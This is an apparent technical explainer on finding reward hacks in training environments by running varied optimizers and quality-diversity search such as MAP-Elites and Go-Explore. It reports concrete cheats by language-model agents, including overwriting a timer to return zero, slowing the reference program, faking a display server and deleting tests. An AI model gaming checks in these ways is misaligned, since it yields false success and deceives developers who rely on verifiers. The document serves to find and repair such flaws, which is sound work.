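# Using diverse optimizers and quality-diversity search to find exploits in training environments

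## What it means to test an environment by optimizing against it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in an *environment*, a simulated world or task with its own rules and scoring. Each attempt receives a numerical score, the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make whatever led to a high reward more likely. Designers rely on high reward and good behaviour going together, but sometimes the agent learns to score well in a way nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

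Testers run one or more *optimizers* in an environment before anyone trains or deploys an agent there, then examine how the optimizers achieved high scores. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour. It can be a reinforcement learning algorithm, an evolutionary algorithm that creates variants of its best candidates, or a language model instructed to cheat.

### The boat race

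The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI was training agents in 2016. Human players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who describe the case in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way up the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

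The circling is an *exploit*, a repeatable way to score highly that the environment's designer did not intend. Repeatability matters because a learner can't learn from a lucky accident that never recurs.

The *verifier* is the program or judge that decides whether an agent did the task and gives the reward. In CoastRunners it is the game's points counter. In environments that train language models to write software, it is usually a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how these environments are usually built. Developers take a public code repository, pick a reported issue that somebody later fixed, and roll the code back to before the fix. The agent receives the old code and a description of the issue. Hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code then run on the agent's final code. Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the issue, as hitting targets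 was a proxy for racing. An agent that tampers with the tests, hard-codes answers to the test inputs, or exits early with a success status can get the same reward, and training then reinforces the trick as it would a real fix.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) call a verifier hackable when an agent can get full marks from it without doing what the task requires.

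### Reward bugs, simulator bugs and honest surprises

A *reward bug* is a flaw in the scoring that rewards something other than the intended task. The lagoon case involved a reward bug, since the water and the boats behaved as they should. A *simulator bug* is a flaw in the simulated world, such as a wall that bodies can pass through or a collision that creates energy.

Karl Sims encountered faults in both the score and the simulator in the 1990s while evolving virtual creatures, bodies made of connected blocks that moved in simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells his experience among many first-hand anecdotes from the field. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground, evolution produced tall, rigid towers that toppled over. The simulator modeled the fall correctly, so the fault was in the score.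 Sims fixed it by letting each body settle before scoring began. When he tried to evolve swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator computed motion in steps, using a simple method whose errors grew at high speed, and those errors added energy that pushed the creature through the water. Sims had to patch the physics, because no change to the score would have fixed this.

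Some surprises are good solutions that had not occurred to anyone. Lehman and colleagues also describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients and were penalized for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best to overshoot by one step. In one run, however, evolution produced a step counter that let the organism stop exactly at the end.

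An optimizer can find surprising solutions, but a person who knows what the environment is for has to judge whether each one is good or an exploit. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare a robot that flipped a Lego block over, when its designers wanted it to stack the block, with Move 37, the strange and pivotal move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They place the two on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to separate good solutions from bad ones.

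Reward bugs and simulator bugs can be hard to tell apart, especially in software tasks. Suppose a repository has been rolled back to before a fix but still contains the later history, and the agent reads the fix there. The tests are correct but the environment exposes the answer, so this is closer to a simulator bug. A harder case is KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips. Zhong and colleagues point out that its verifier timed each program with an ordinary Python function, which the agent could overwrite so that it always returned zero, giving an infinite speedup. It is unclear which kind of bug this is, but either way the repair is to put the timer where the agent can't change it.

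### Why search finds what reading misses

A reviewer reads an environment's code with the intended behaviour in mind, whereas an optimizer's search is not guided by that intention. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game level in which one wall lacked the collision surface that stops bodies passing through. A scripted agent followed its precomputed paths and never touched the flaw, but a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for getting nearer to its goals quickly learned to walk through the wall. Although the researchers already knew about the flaw, the demonstration shows that the scripted agent missed it because it could only go where somebody had expected an agent to go.

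A more general reason is that the outcome of many programs cannot be predicted without running them, a well-known result from theoretical computer science that Lehman and colleagues mention. A scoring rule and the physics may each look fine when read, but some long sequence of actions may still make them interact badly.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report similar experience from a large training run in *Avalon-M1*. They audited their environments before training a language model on 147 of them, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Many classes of flaw first turned up in the agents' attempts rather than in code review, though this is one team's judgement. The 305 fixes cover crashes and broken tasks as well as exploits, so they are not a count of what review missed.

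Search finds only flaws that increase reward and that the optimizer can reach. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would never find. If a weak optimizer finds no exploits, that is therefore little evidence that a stronger one would find none.

Searching for exploits *before* training lets developers repair an environment before a model learns to exploit it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small language models on coding problems with known loopholes. A model that hardly ever cheated at the start could discover a loophole and rapidly come to use it more often, and the initial rate of cheating did not determine how soon at least half of all attempts were cheats. Their 325 runs, on models of at most four billion parameters, took about 9,000 GPU hours, which indicates how much compute it can take to learn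 about loopholes by training on them. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) notes that cheating attempts can also contaminate the examples that developers collect for later fine-tuning, besides producing misleading rewards during reinforcement learning.

It is less settled how much damage a missed flaw does. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment on a set of programming problems in which training with leaky tests changed scores on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Environments still need monitoring after an early search for flaws. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports screening environments with cheating agents before training and auditing throughout training, because a changing model may discover shortcuts that the screening missed.

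### How one exploit hides the others

If CoastRunners had a second lagoon, with targets a little further apart than in the first, an agent that maximizes its score would tend to settle in the better lagoon, and the next agent, trained from a different random start, might do the same. The tester would then discover the second exploit only after moving the better lagoon's targets and training again. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical obstacle in game testing at Electronic Arts, where twenty independent runs of one learner on an ice hockey game ended in just two scoring strategies.

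Environments often do contain hidden exploits. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must set up a virtual display offering three screen resolutions. Language-model agents passed the verifier by installing empty packages with the right names, launching a dummy process that looked like the display server, and replacing the query program with a script that printed the three resolutions. Checking that the query program is genuine would not block the other tricks.

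A single learner can still be useful. If repairs are quick and reruns take few resources, a tester can repair each exploit the learner finds, then run it again to find the next. Zarov and colleagues saw something like this without planning it when they removed the fixes from a repository's history and agents began downloading them from the network. Using varied learners could be worth the extra resources because it saves rounds of repair, or because it reaches exploits that the single learner would never find in any number of rounds. These are different benefits, and each needs its own evidence.

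Testers can vary a search in three ways.

1. They can change the algorithm, for instance by running evolution alongside reinforcement learning, or one language model alongside another.
2. They can keep the algorithm and reward difference. Novelty search rewards behaviour for being unlike what came before, and quality-diversity search collects many unlike behaviours that each score well for their kind.
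3. They can change what the searcher knows or faces, by showing it the verifier's source code, say, or by repairing the verifier and sending the same searcher back in.

An experiment that does two of these at once cannot show which one produced the extra exploits. In a case from Zhong and colleagues, only the searcher's knowledge changed much. On one KernelBench task, the verifier divided the reference program's running time by the agent's. Agents that could read the verifier tried slowing the reference program down on two occasions, and one reported a speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without the source code, no agent tried it. If the agents with the source code had also been running on a new model, a tester might have credited the model with the exploit.

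### Counting exploits

*Exploit coverage* is the share of an environment's distinct exploits that a search has found. If E is the set of all distinct exploits in the environment and F the set that the search found, then

coverage = |F| / |E|.

E is usually unknown, because nobody has a full list of an environment's exploits. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does so in 89 command-line tasks, placing the solution and tests in a folder that the agent is told not to explore and using monitors to record any intrusion. The list still covers only the planted flaws, so an agent that beats the verifier some other way is recorded as not hacking. Without planted flaws, a tester can pool the exploits that all the searchers found and use the pool in place of E. The pool can be smaller than E but never larger, so this substitute can overstate the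 share of exploits that each searcher found.

Counting exploits also requires a rule for when two of them are the same. The three display tricks count as one exploit under the heading "faked the environment", but as three if each needs its own patch. The finer count is more useful to someone who has to repair the environment.

Counting distinct exploits is different from measuring how often a searcher cheats. Suppose an environment has ten exploits. One searcher cheats successfully in 90 of 100 attempts, always by deleting the tests. Another succeeds in only 10 of 100, but uses five different exploits. The first has an attack success rate (the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that receive the reward) of 90 percent and coverage (the share of the exploits found) of 10 percent. The second has an attack success rate of 10 percent and coverage of 50 percent. Someone monitoring a training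 run may care more about the success rate, but a tester who wants to fix the exploits should prefer the second searcher.

Much of the published evidence is about how often exploits occur. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that 13 language models exploited their tasks in 0 to 13.9 percent of runs, depending on the model, and separately sorted the exploits into six categories. A high rate can come from a single category, and one category can include many different exploits.

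Large totals can mislead in the same way. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports over 40,000 adversarial trials on 1,860 tasks that yielded 3,632 recorded exploits in 331 hackable environments, or about eleven per environment. Zhong and colleagues give the same 3,632 recordings but 323 environments, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives 409. The whole gap between 323 and 409 lies in one family of overlapping benchmarks, so the most likely explanation is that the two papers merged duplicates differently. None of the three environment counts is a count of distinct exploits, because an environment with several independent flaws counts once.

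The central question is how many more distinct exploits a varied set of searchers finds than a single strong learner, when both have the same budget of simulation steps, compute or attempts. The single strong learner is the best available optimizer, run alone as many times as the budget allows.

The most direct evidence on whether diverse optimizers find more exploits comes from controlled comparisons at a matched budget. These comparisons come from games and software testing, where the flaws may not resemble those in a language model's training environment. Theoretical results give assumptions under which a second searcher must help, but real searchers may not meet them. Case reports establish that a particular optimizer found a particular exploit, usually without recording which others looked and missed it. Audits of environments for language-model agents examine the flaws of most practical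 interest, but a count of hackable tasks doesn't show how many exploits each task has. Reports from training runs describe exploits that earlier screening missed, but they don't show whether more varied screening would have found them.

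## How the search methods work and which exploits each tends to reach

To find an exploit, an optimizer must first produce the behaviour by chance and then keep it long enough to improve it. Search methods differ in where they add randomness and what they keep, and both affect which exploits they reach. The papers that introduced these methods measured task performance rather than the number of exploits found, so claims about which exploits each method reaches are mostly inferences from how the methods work.

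### Policy gradients

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. It is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are its parameters. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the network gives each possible action a probability and the agent draws its action at random accordingly. After a batch of attempts, training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the direction of change as

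∇F(θ) = E[ R(a) ∇ log p(a; θ) ],

where θ stands for the parameters, a for the sequence of actions in one attempt, R(a) for its total reward, p(a; θ) for the probability of that sequence under the current policy, and E for the average over attempts.

Training can only estimate this average from attempts the agent has made. If clumsy versions of an exploit already earn slightly more reward, following the gradient leads to the full exploit in small steps. The agent probably found the lagoon exploit in CoastRunners this way, since every target gave points immediately.

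Exploits are much harder to find when rewards are sparse. Suppose an exploit needs 20 particular actions in a row, and the agent has four choices at each step and gets no reward until the end. A policy that chooses evenly at random gets the sequence right about once in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) tries. The odds may get worse during training, because a policy that has learned to race well rarely takes strange actions.

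In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and rewarded it only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO received no reward in a billion frames. This was the intended task, but PPO would also have missed an exploit that took as many steps to reach.

Even when the agent finds the exploit, long attempts also make it hard to determine which actions earned the reward, because the reward arrives as one total for many actions. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in the gradient estimate (its variance) grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps. Developers often reduce this noise by *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less, but discounting biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects. A trick that is rewarded long after the agent performs it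 is therefore hard to learn with or without discounting.

### Off-policy learning and the entropy bonus

PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, meaning it needs fresh attempts for each round of updates. *Off-policy* algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it. Reuse should help with rare exploits, because the algorithm can learn many times from one lucky step.

Soft Actor-Critic is an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, define its objective as

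J(π) = Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ].

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and H is the *entropy* of the policy π in that state, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the possible actions. The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. As α falls to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one.

According to Haarnoja and colleagues, the bonus makes the policy explore more widely while still dropping clearly unpromising options, and give equal probability to actions that look equally good. This should make an agent take longer to settle on one exploit and stop trying others. However, the bonus applies to randomness in single actions, not to differences in what the agent ends up doing, so a boat that jitters its rudder can collect the bonus while circling the same lagoon. A Gaussian (bell curve) policy, which Haarnoja and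 colleagues give as an example, is also limited because it has only one peak. It can't make a hard left and a hard right both likely without making straight ahead even more likely.

The paper also reports that the algorithm performs very similarly across random seeds. This consistency is useful to developers training an agent, but less useful to a tester who hopes reruns will find different exploits. Runs with similar scores may still behave differently, though.

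### Evolution strategies

Policy gradients add randomness to the actions, while evolution strategies add it to the policy's parameters. The procedure makes many copies of the current network, adds different random noise to each, and lets each copy play a whole episode. It then moves the parameters towards the noise that went with high scores:

θ ← θ + η · (1/nσ) Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

There are n copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score, σ sets the size of the noise, and η sets the size of the step.

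In evolution strategies, each copy of the network keeps its noise for the whole episode, so a copy that leans left keeps leaning left, whereas random noise in single actions tends to cancel out over time. Evolution strategies should therefore be better at reaching exploits that need sustained odd behaviour. They also use only the episode's total score, and Salimans and colleagues show that the noise-related term that grows with episode length in policy gradients does not grow in evolution strategies.

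The researchers also found that evolution strategies taught a simulated humanoid to walk sideways and backwards, gaits they say never appear with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. This was a side observation in a benchmark study, not a count of behaviours at a matched budget, but it suggests that changing the algorithm can change the kind of solution a tester sees.

Other features make the search less likely to find rare exploits. The method improves the average score of many networks with similar parameters. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) stresses that it does not aim to estimate the gradient at any single setting of the parameters. An exploit that only a precisely tuned network can perform adds little to such an average. Salimans and colleagues also replaced raw scores with ranks so that outliers would not dominate the update. If one copy finds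 an exploit worth a hundred times the usual score, it counts only as the best of its batch. That is sensible for training, but a tester should save such episodes before the scores are converted to ranks.

Any comparison also depends on how one measures the budget. To match A3C, another policy-gradient algorithm, on most Atari games, evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much data but only about a third of the computation. They will therefore look worse if the budget is measured in simulation steps than if it is measured in compute.

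### Novelty search

All of these methods follow the score, which can lead them away from what they are looking for. Researchers call such a score deceptive. In a maze, for example, a robot that tries to get closer to the exit may end up in a dead end right beside it.

Novelty search avoids this by ignoring the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measure the novelty of a behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

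ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The distance is between behaviour descriptors, the few measured features by which a tester counts behaviours as alike or different. If the descriptor is where a robot ends up, k is 3, and the three nearest earlier end points are 2, 3 and 7 metres away, the novelty is 4. A behaviour whose novelty exceeds a set threshold enters the archive, so the search has a record of where it has been.

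Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze with misleading dead ends, changing only the reward between experiments. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, about the same as selecting parents at random, which solved it in 4 of 40. Rewarding novelty solved it in 39 of 40. On an easier maze, both rewards always led to a solution, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while rewarding closeness needed about 56,000.

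Novelty search can find a simulator bug that gives no reward, such as one that lets a robot slip through a wall, because the robot only has to end up somewhere new. But the search doesn't select for higher-scoring versions of the exploits it finds. If it describes a boat by its final position, circling the lagoon faster doesn't count as new, so the exploit may stay in the archive with an unremarkable score. The tester also has to record the scores separately, since the search doesn't use them.

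Novelty search also does poorly in open spaces. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and searching for the goal directly succeeded in 2. Similarly, if a game level has a hole in its boundary, novelty search would probably find it and could then use the rest of the run to collect new positions outside the map, so it would help to repair the hole before continuing.

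### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites uses both novelty and the score. It divides the space of behaviours into a grid of cells and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell, its *elite* (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). It first fills some cells with random solutions, then repeats four steps.

1. Selection: pick one of the stored elites at random.
2. Variation: make a changed copy of it, by random mutation or by combining it with another elite.
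3. Placement: run the copy, record its score and descriptors, and find the cell where it belongs.
4. Replacement: store the copy if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current elite, and otherwise discard it.

A solution competes only with others in its cell, so a strange behaviour with a middling score can survive. It is as likely to be picked for variation as the best solution on the map. This gives the search time to turn a weak exploit into a strong one.

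A search may also reach an exploit through quite different behaviours. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages often passed through many regions of the map. A search confined to one region might never have produced those elites.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on evolving small neural networks for a pattern-recognition task. Each method had the same number of evaluations and 20 runs. MAP-Elites filled the most cells and also found the best single solution. Random sampling filled more cells than a standard evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, because that algorithm kept producing variants of its current best solution. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary. The number of filled cells also doesn't measure how many exploits a method finds, since most cells might contain legitimate solutions and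 one cell might cover several exploits.

An empty cell doesn't tell the tester much either. The behaviour may be impossible, or the search may simply have failed to produce it.

### A three-by-three grid for a racing game

Take an invented racing game in which each run lasts five minutes, long enough for three laps. The score is 10 points for every pickup the car collects plus 200 for every lap it finishes. The designer wants complete races. A tester chooses laps finished and pickups per minute as the descriptors, runs MAP-Elites, and gets these best scores:

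| Laps finished | Fewer than 10 pickups a minute | 10 to 19 pickups a minute | 20 or more pickups a minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 750 | 1,800 |
| One or two | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Three | 900 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

A car that races properly gets the best score, 2,000. It finishes three laps and collects 28 pickups a minute, earning 600 points for the laps and 1,400 for the pickups. A learner that maximized the score would drive this way, and the tester would find nothing wrong.

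The 1,800 in the top right cell is suspicious because a car that never finishes a lap should not come close to the best racer. The tester replays the run and finds the car circling in a car park, where pickups keep reappearing and it collects 36 of them a minute.

Early in the search, this car might have circled clumsily, making 22 pickups a minute and scoring 1,100 points. If another car finished three laps and scored 1,500, a search that kept only the highest scorers would have dropped the circling car. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other car occupies its cell. Once all nine cells are full, the algorithm picks the circling car for variation one time in nine, and eventually a variant makes tighter circles and replaces it.

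The exploit matters even though it is not yet the best strategy. An agent that learned to collect 45 pickups a minute in the car park would score 2,250, which is more than it would score by racing.

The grid can still leave out a second exploit. Suppose another car park allows 30 pickups a minute, for 1,500 points. That run would fall in the same cell as the first exploit, and the grid would keep only the first, which scores higher. Adding another descriptor, such as which third of the track the car spends most of its time in, would separate the two if the car parks are in different thirds. But it would raise the number of cells from 9 to 27, and every further descriptor with three bands would triple it again.

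In *MAP-Elites to Generate a Team of Agents that Elicits Diverse Automated Gameplay* (2021), Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana proposed something similar for real games and named debugging as one possible use. Their agents plan ahead by simulating possible continuations of the game. Each agent has weights that set how much it values goals such as winning, exploring, killing enemies or collecting items. MAP-Elites varies the weights and places each agent on a grid according to two statistics of its play, such as its score and the share of the map it visited. They tried this on three simple arcade games, with 33 configurations in total, and obtained agents that played in different ways. They did not test how many bugs the agents would find.

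The paper's rule for choosing elites would need changing for exploit-hunting. It keeps the agent in each cell that finishes the game fastest, whatever its score, so an agent that circles for points until time runs out would lose its place to almost any other agent in the cell. The circling agent would keep its place only if the score were one of the two descriptors, because few ordinary agents would then land in the same cell.

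### Go-Explore

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and ways to get there. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it to avoid two failures. In *detachment*, an algorithm loses track of promising places it reached earlier. In *derailment*, random exploratory actions divert the agent before it can return to such a place.

Go-Explore picks a stored state, favoring promising ones, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there, for example by taking random actions. It adds any new states to the archive and repeats. In a simulator, it can return instantly by reloading the saved state. There are too many states to store them all, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells. If it finds a route to a known cell that scores higher or takes fewer steps, it replaces the stored route. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, compares the process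 to turning on the lights in one room of a house, then in the adjacent rooms, until the whole house is lit.

This makes long action sequences much easier to find. Suppose the exploit that needed 20 exact actions, with four choices each, takes the agent into a new cell after every fifth action. From the right cell, random actions produce the next five correct ones about once in 4⁵, or 1,024, tries, so all four stretches take about 4,100 tries on average. Even if only one try in a hundred starts from the right cell, the total is around 410,000 instead of 1.1 trillion. The advantage disappears if the algorithm can't distinguish the intermediate stages and puts them all in one cell.

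On the robot arm task where PPO found no reward, Go-Explore learned to put the object on each of four shelves. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a learner that received a bonus for visiting rarely seen cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore. It found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, so the choice of cells alone does not explain Go-Explore's success. In some of Go-Explore's solutions the arm threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it set the object down gently.

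The definition of a cell strongly affects the result. In the Atari game Pitfall, Go-Explore averaged about 7,000 points when it grouped states by shrunken screen images, and about 102,600 when it grouped them by room number and the agent's coordinates. The algorithm could easily lose an exploit that depends on something off the screen, such as a hidden counter, when it merges states that look the same. Looping exploits can also be lost, because a loop leads back to known cells and survives only if its higher score makes it the preferred route to one of them.

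A tester can replay Go-Explore's routes exactly to reproduce what happened, but a small disturbance may make the agent fail to follow them. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore use the routes as demonstrations to train a policy in a version of the game with added randomness. A tester could do the same to check whether an agent could learn an exploit, or whether the exploit works only when every frame is identical. Other researchers have since used Go-Explore to look for bugs in games.

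### From search to repair

The tester first chooses descriptors. At least one should measure what the designer wants, such as finished laps, separately from the score, because a high score without the intended achievement is a clear sign of a reward bug. Others can help reveal simulator bugs. For instance, the largest jump in position between two frames might show that a car passed through a wall.

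During the search, the tester should save the random seed, score, and policy or action sequence of every high-scoring run, including runs that a better one later replaces in the archive. Otherwise, there would be no record of the second car park in the racing game.

The next step is to replay the candidates, because one good result may be luck and may put the candidate in the wrong cell. Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana had each agent play 100 times before placing it on the grid, because fewer plays gave unrepresentative averages and 1,000 took too long. At that rate, 250 rounds of MAP-Elites take 25,000 games, and a fair comparison has to count them all in the budget.

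A person then watches the replays and decides which are exploits. It makes sense to start with the replays whose scores are high for their cell, like the 1,800 with no laps, rather than those with the highest scores overall.

Many candidates will be versions of the same trick. To group them by the repair they need, the tester can fix the flaw behind one candidate and run the others again. Those that no longer get a high reward probably relied on the same flaw. This test is less reliable when the fix changes the physics, because a recorded action sequence can then fail even if the flaw it exploits is still there. In that case, the tester should let the optimizer adjust the candidates for a while before counting them as fixed.

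After the repairs, restarting the search from the saved archive can quickly find variants that get around the patch, while restarting from nothing may find different exploits. A tester can also mask the reward that one agent exploited and train the next agent without repairing the environment first.

### Choosing descriptors before the exploits are known

The main objection to MAP-Elites and novelty search as testing tools is that testers must choose the descriptors before they know what the exploits are. The number of laps completed worked well as a descriptor in the racing game because the exploit happened to involve skipping laps. A car that drives through a wall and still finishes three laps would be grouped with cars that race normally, and MAP-Elites would discard it if it scored less than the best of them.

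Lehman and Stanley advise choosing a measure that distinguishes the kinds of behaviour one is looking for, which is difficult if the behaviour is unknown. Their maze experiments suggest that the measure can be quite crude. They divided the maze into squares and treated robots that ended in the same square as identical. Performance suffered only on the two coarsest grids, the worst of which had 16 squares and took about three times as many evaluations as the original. Very detailed measures did no harm, and novelty search still solved the maze when the measure recorded the robot's position 200 times per run.

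Using distance from the goal as the descriptor did hurt, cutting the successes to 11 of 40. This descriptor treats two robots as the same if they are equally far from the goal, even when they are on opposite sides of the maze. So a descriptor can be coarse as long as it keeps very different behaviours apart. Position was an obvious thing to measure here because the task was to reach a certain place, but a tester looking for unknown exploits has no such hint.

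One reply is to let a program learn the descriptors. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, film each run and feed a few frames to CLIP, a neural network trained to represent images as lists of numbers. Runs that look different get different numbers, so nobody has to decide which differences matter. The descriptor has 2,560 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they use a growing archive with a fixed number of cells. If a new behaviour is further from every existing cell centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it gets its own cell and one of those two is removed. Otherwise, the new solution has to beat the elite of its nearest cell to replace it. An autoencoder, a network that learns a short summary from which it can reconstruct the original, could compress the descriptors instead, but this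 takes extra computation.

Learned descriptors would probably separate a car that circles in a car park from one that races. But some visual differences aren't useful to a tester, and CLIP represents only what is visible, so it wouldn't help with a hacker agent that overwrites a timer or deletes a test. A tester would need other descriptors for that, such as which files the agent changed.

Another option is to keep several archives with different descriptors. The wall-passing car may look ordinary on a map of laps and pickups but stand out on a map of speed and position, and it needs to stand out on only one of them. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*, a survey of these methods in games by Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, mentions a version of MAP-Elites that combines two maps. The drawback of keeping several archives is that the same budget has to fill more cells.

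Some of those cells will stay empty whatever the tester does. Gravina and colleagues describe a project that generated small Super Mario scenes and sorted them by which of eight game mechanics a player used. The search filled an average of about 100 of the 256 possible cells, partly because the mechanics depend on one another. For example, a player can't kill an enemy without jumping.

One version of MAP-Elites moves the boundaries between cells to match where solutions fall. This makes better use of the cells in crowded regions, but it may be a poor choice for finding rare exploits. Cells become wide where few solutions fall, so two unusual behaviours are more likely to compete for the same cell.

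Learned descriptors and multiple archives reduce the risk of overlooking an exploit, but both still rely on assumptions about which differences in behaviour matter. This is a reason to also run an ordinary score-maximizing learner, which needs no descriptors and may find a high-scoring exploit that shares a cell with normal behaviour in every archive.

### Environments with an opponent

In a game between two sides, a high score may come from a flaw in the game or from a weak opponent. If the tester keeps the opponent fixed, the search may find many strategies that work only against that opponent.

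Anne and colleagues designed Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, or GAME, to evolve both sides in turn. It starts with a fixed, random set of blue players and searches for red players that beat them, keeping a separate archive for each blue opponent. At the end of the round, it groups the best red players by behaviour and takes one from each group. These become the fixed opponents for the next round, in which the blue side evolves. In an earlier version of the paper, Anne and colleagues used 100 opponents, 25 archive cells for each, and 20 rounds of 100,000 evaluations.

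One of their test games shows how a scoring flaw can depend on the opponent. Two soft robots wrestle, and each is scored on how much of the time it is closer to the centre of the arena than the other. In a later summary, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot that barely moves can get a perfect score if it is slightly closer throughout. A search against weak opponents might stop at that strategy. Standing still should no longer score well against opponents that push back, so the tester would learn whether the problem is the scoring or only the weak opponents.

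GAME trades some variety for stronger play. In a deck-building card game, Anne and colleagues compared it with ordinary MAP-Elites, which evolved decks against a single starting deck. GAME's decks were significantly better in 7 of 10 head-to-head comparisons, with no significant difference in the other three. But GAME covered significantly less of the behaviour space, because it divides its archive among many opponents and often stores similar decks for several of them. A tester who wants a long list of different exploits might therefore do better to run a one-sided search first, then use GAME to check which exploits still work against a competent opponent.

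In follow-up experiments on Pong and two chasing games, Anne and colleagues found that GAME got better results when it chose opponents by their tournament results than by how different their behaviour looked. GAME normally begins each round with results from the previous one. The earlier version of the paper reports that when the researchers started each round without them in a battle game, the search kept finding new solutions throughout. They repeated this only three times and counted new solutions rather than exploits, but the result gives some support for including a fresh start when a tester searches a repaired environment again.

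## What theory predicts about adding a second optimizer

Suppose a tester can do 20 training runs in an environment and has two optimizers. Whether the tester should use one optimizer for all 20 runs or split them between the two depends on how likely each optimizer is to find each exploit. Testers rarely know these probabilities, but an example where they do shows when it is worth giving some of the runs to a second optimizer.

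### Expected coverage from one optimizer and from two

Let pᵢ(A) be the probability that one run of optimizer A finds exploit i. A single run misses the exploit with probability 1 − pᵢ(A). If the runs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ(A))ⁿ. Adding up the chances of finding each exploit at least once gives the expected number of distinct exploits:

D(n runs of A) = Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ(A))ⁿ ].

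Dividing by the number of exploits that exist turns this into expected coverage. If the tester splits the budget into a runs of A and b runs of B, an exploit stays hidden only when every run of both optimizers misses it:

D(a runs of A, b runs of B) = Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ(A))ᵃ (1 − pᵢ(B))ᵇ ].

The table describes an invented environment with four exploits. The second and third columns give each optimizer's chance of finding an exploit in one run, and the other columns give the chance of finding it with the whole budget.

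| Exploit | One run of A | One run of B | 20 runs of A | 20 runs of B | 10 runs of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Expected number found (before rounding) | 1.21 | 0.85 | 2.18 | 3.51 | 3.54 |

The mixture finds 62 percent more exploits than A alone, but less than 1 percent more than B alone. Almost all of the gain over A comes from B being the better optimizer for this job rather than from diversity, and the tester could have had it by running B alone. A fair test of a mixture therefore compares it with the best single method.

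The best method depends on the number of runs. A finds more exploits than B after one run and after two (1.52 against 1.40), but B leads from the third run onward (1.78 against 1.69 at the third) because A keeps finding the same two exploits. A tester who chose A, the single strong learner, after a quick pilot would therefore have the worse method for three or more runs.

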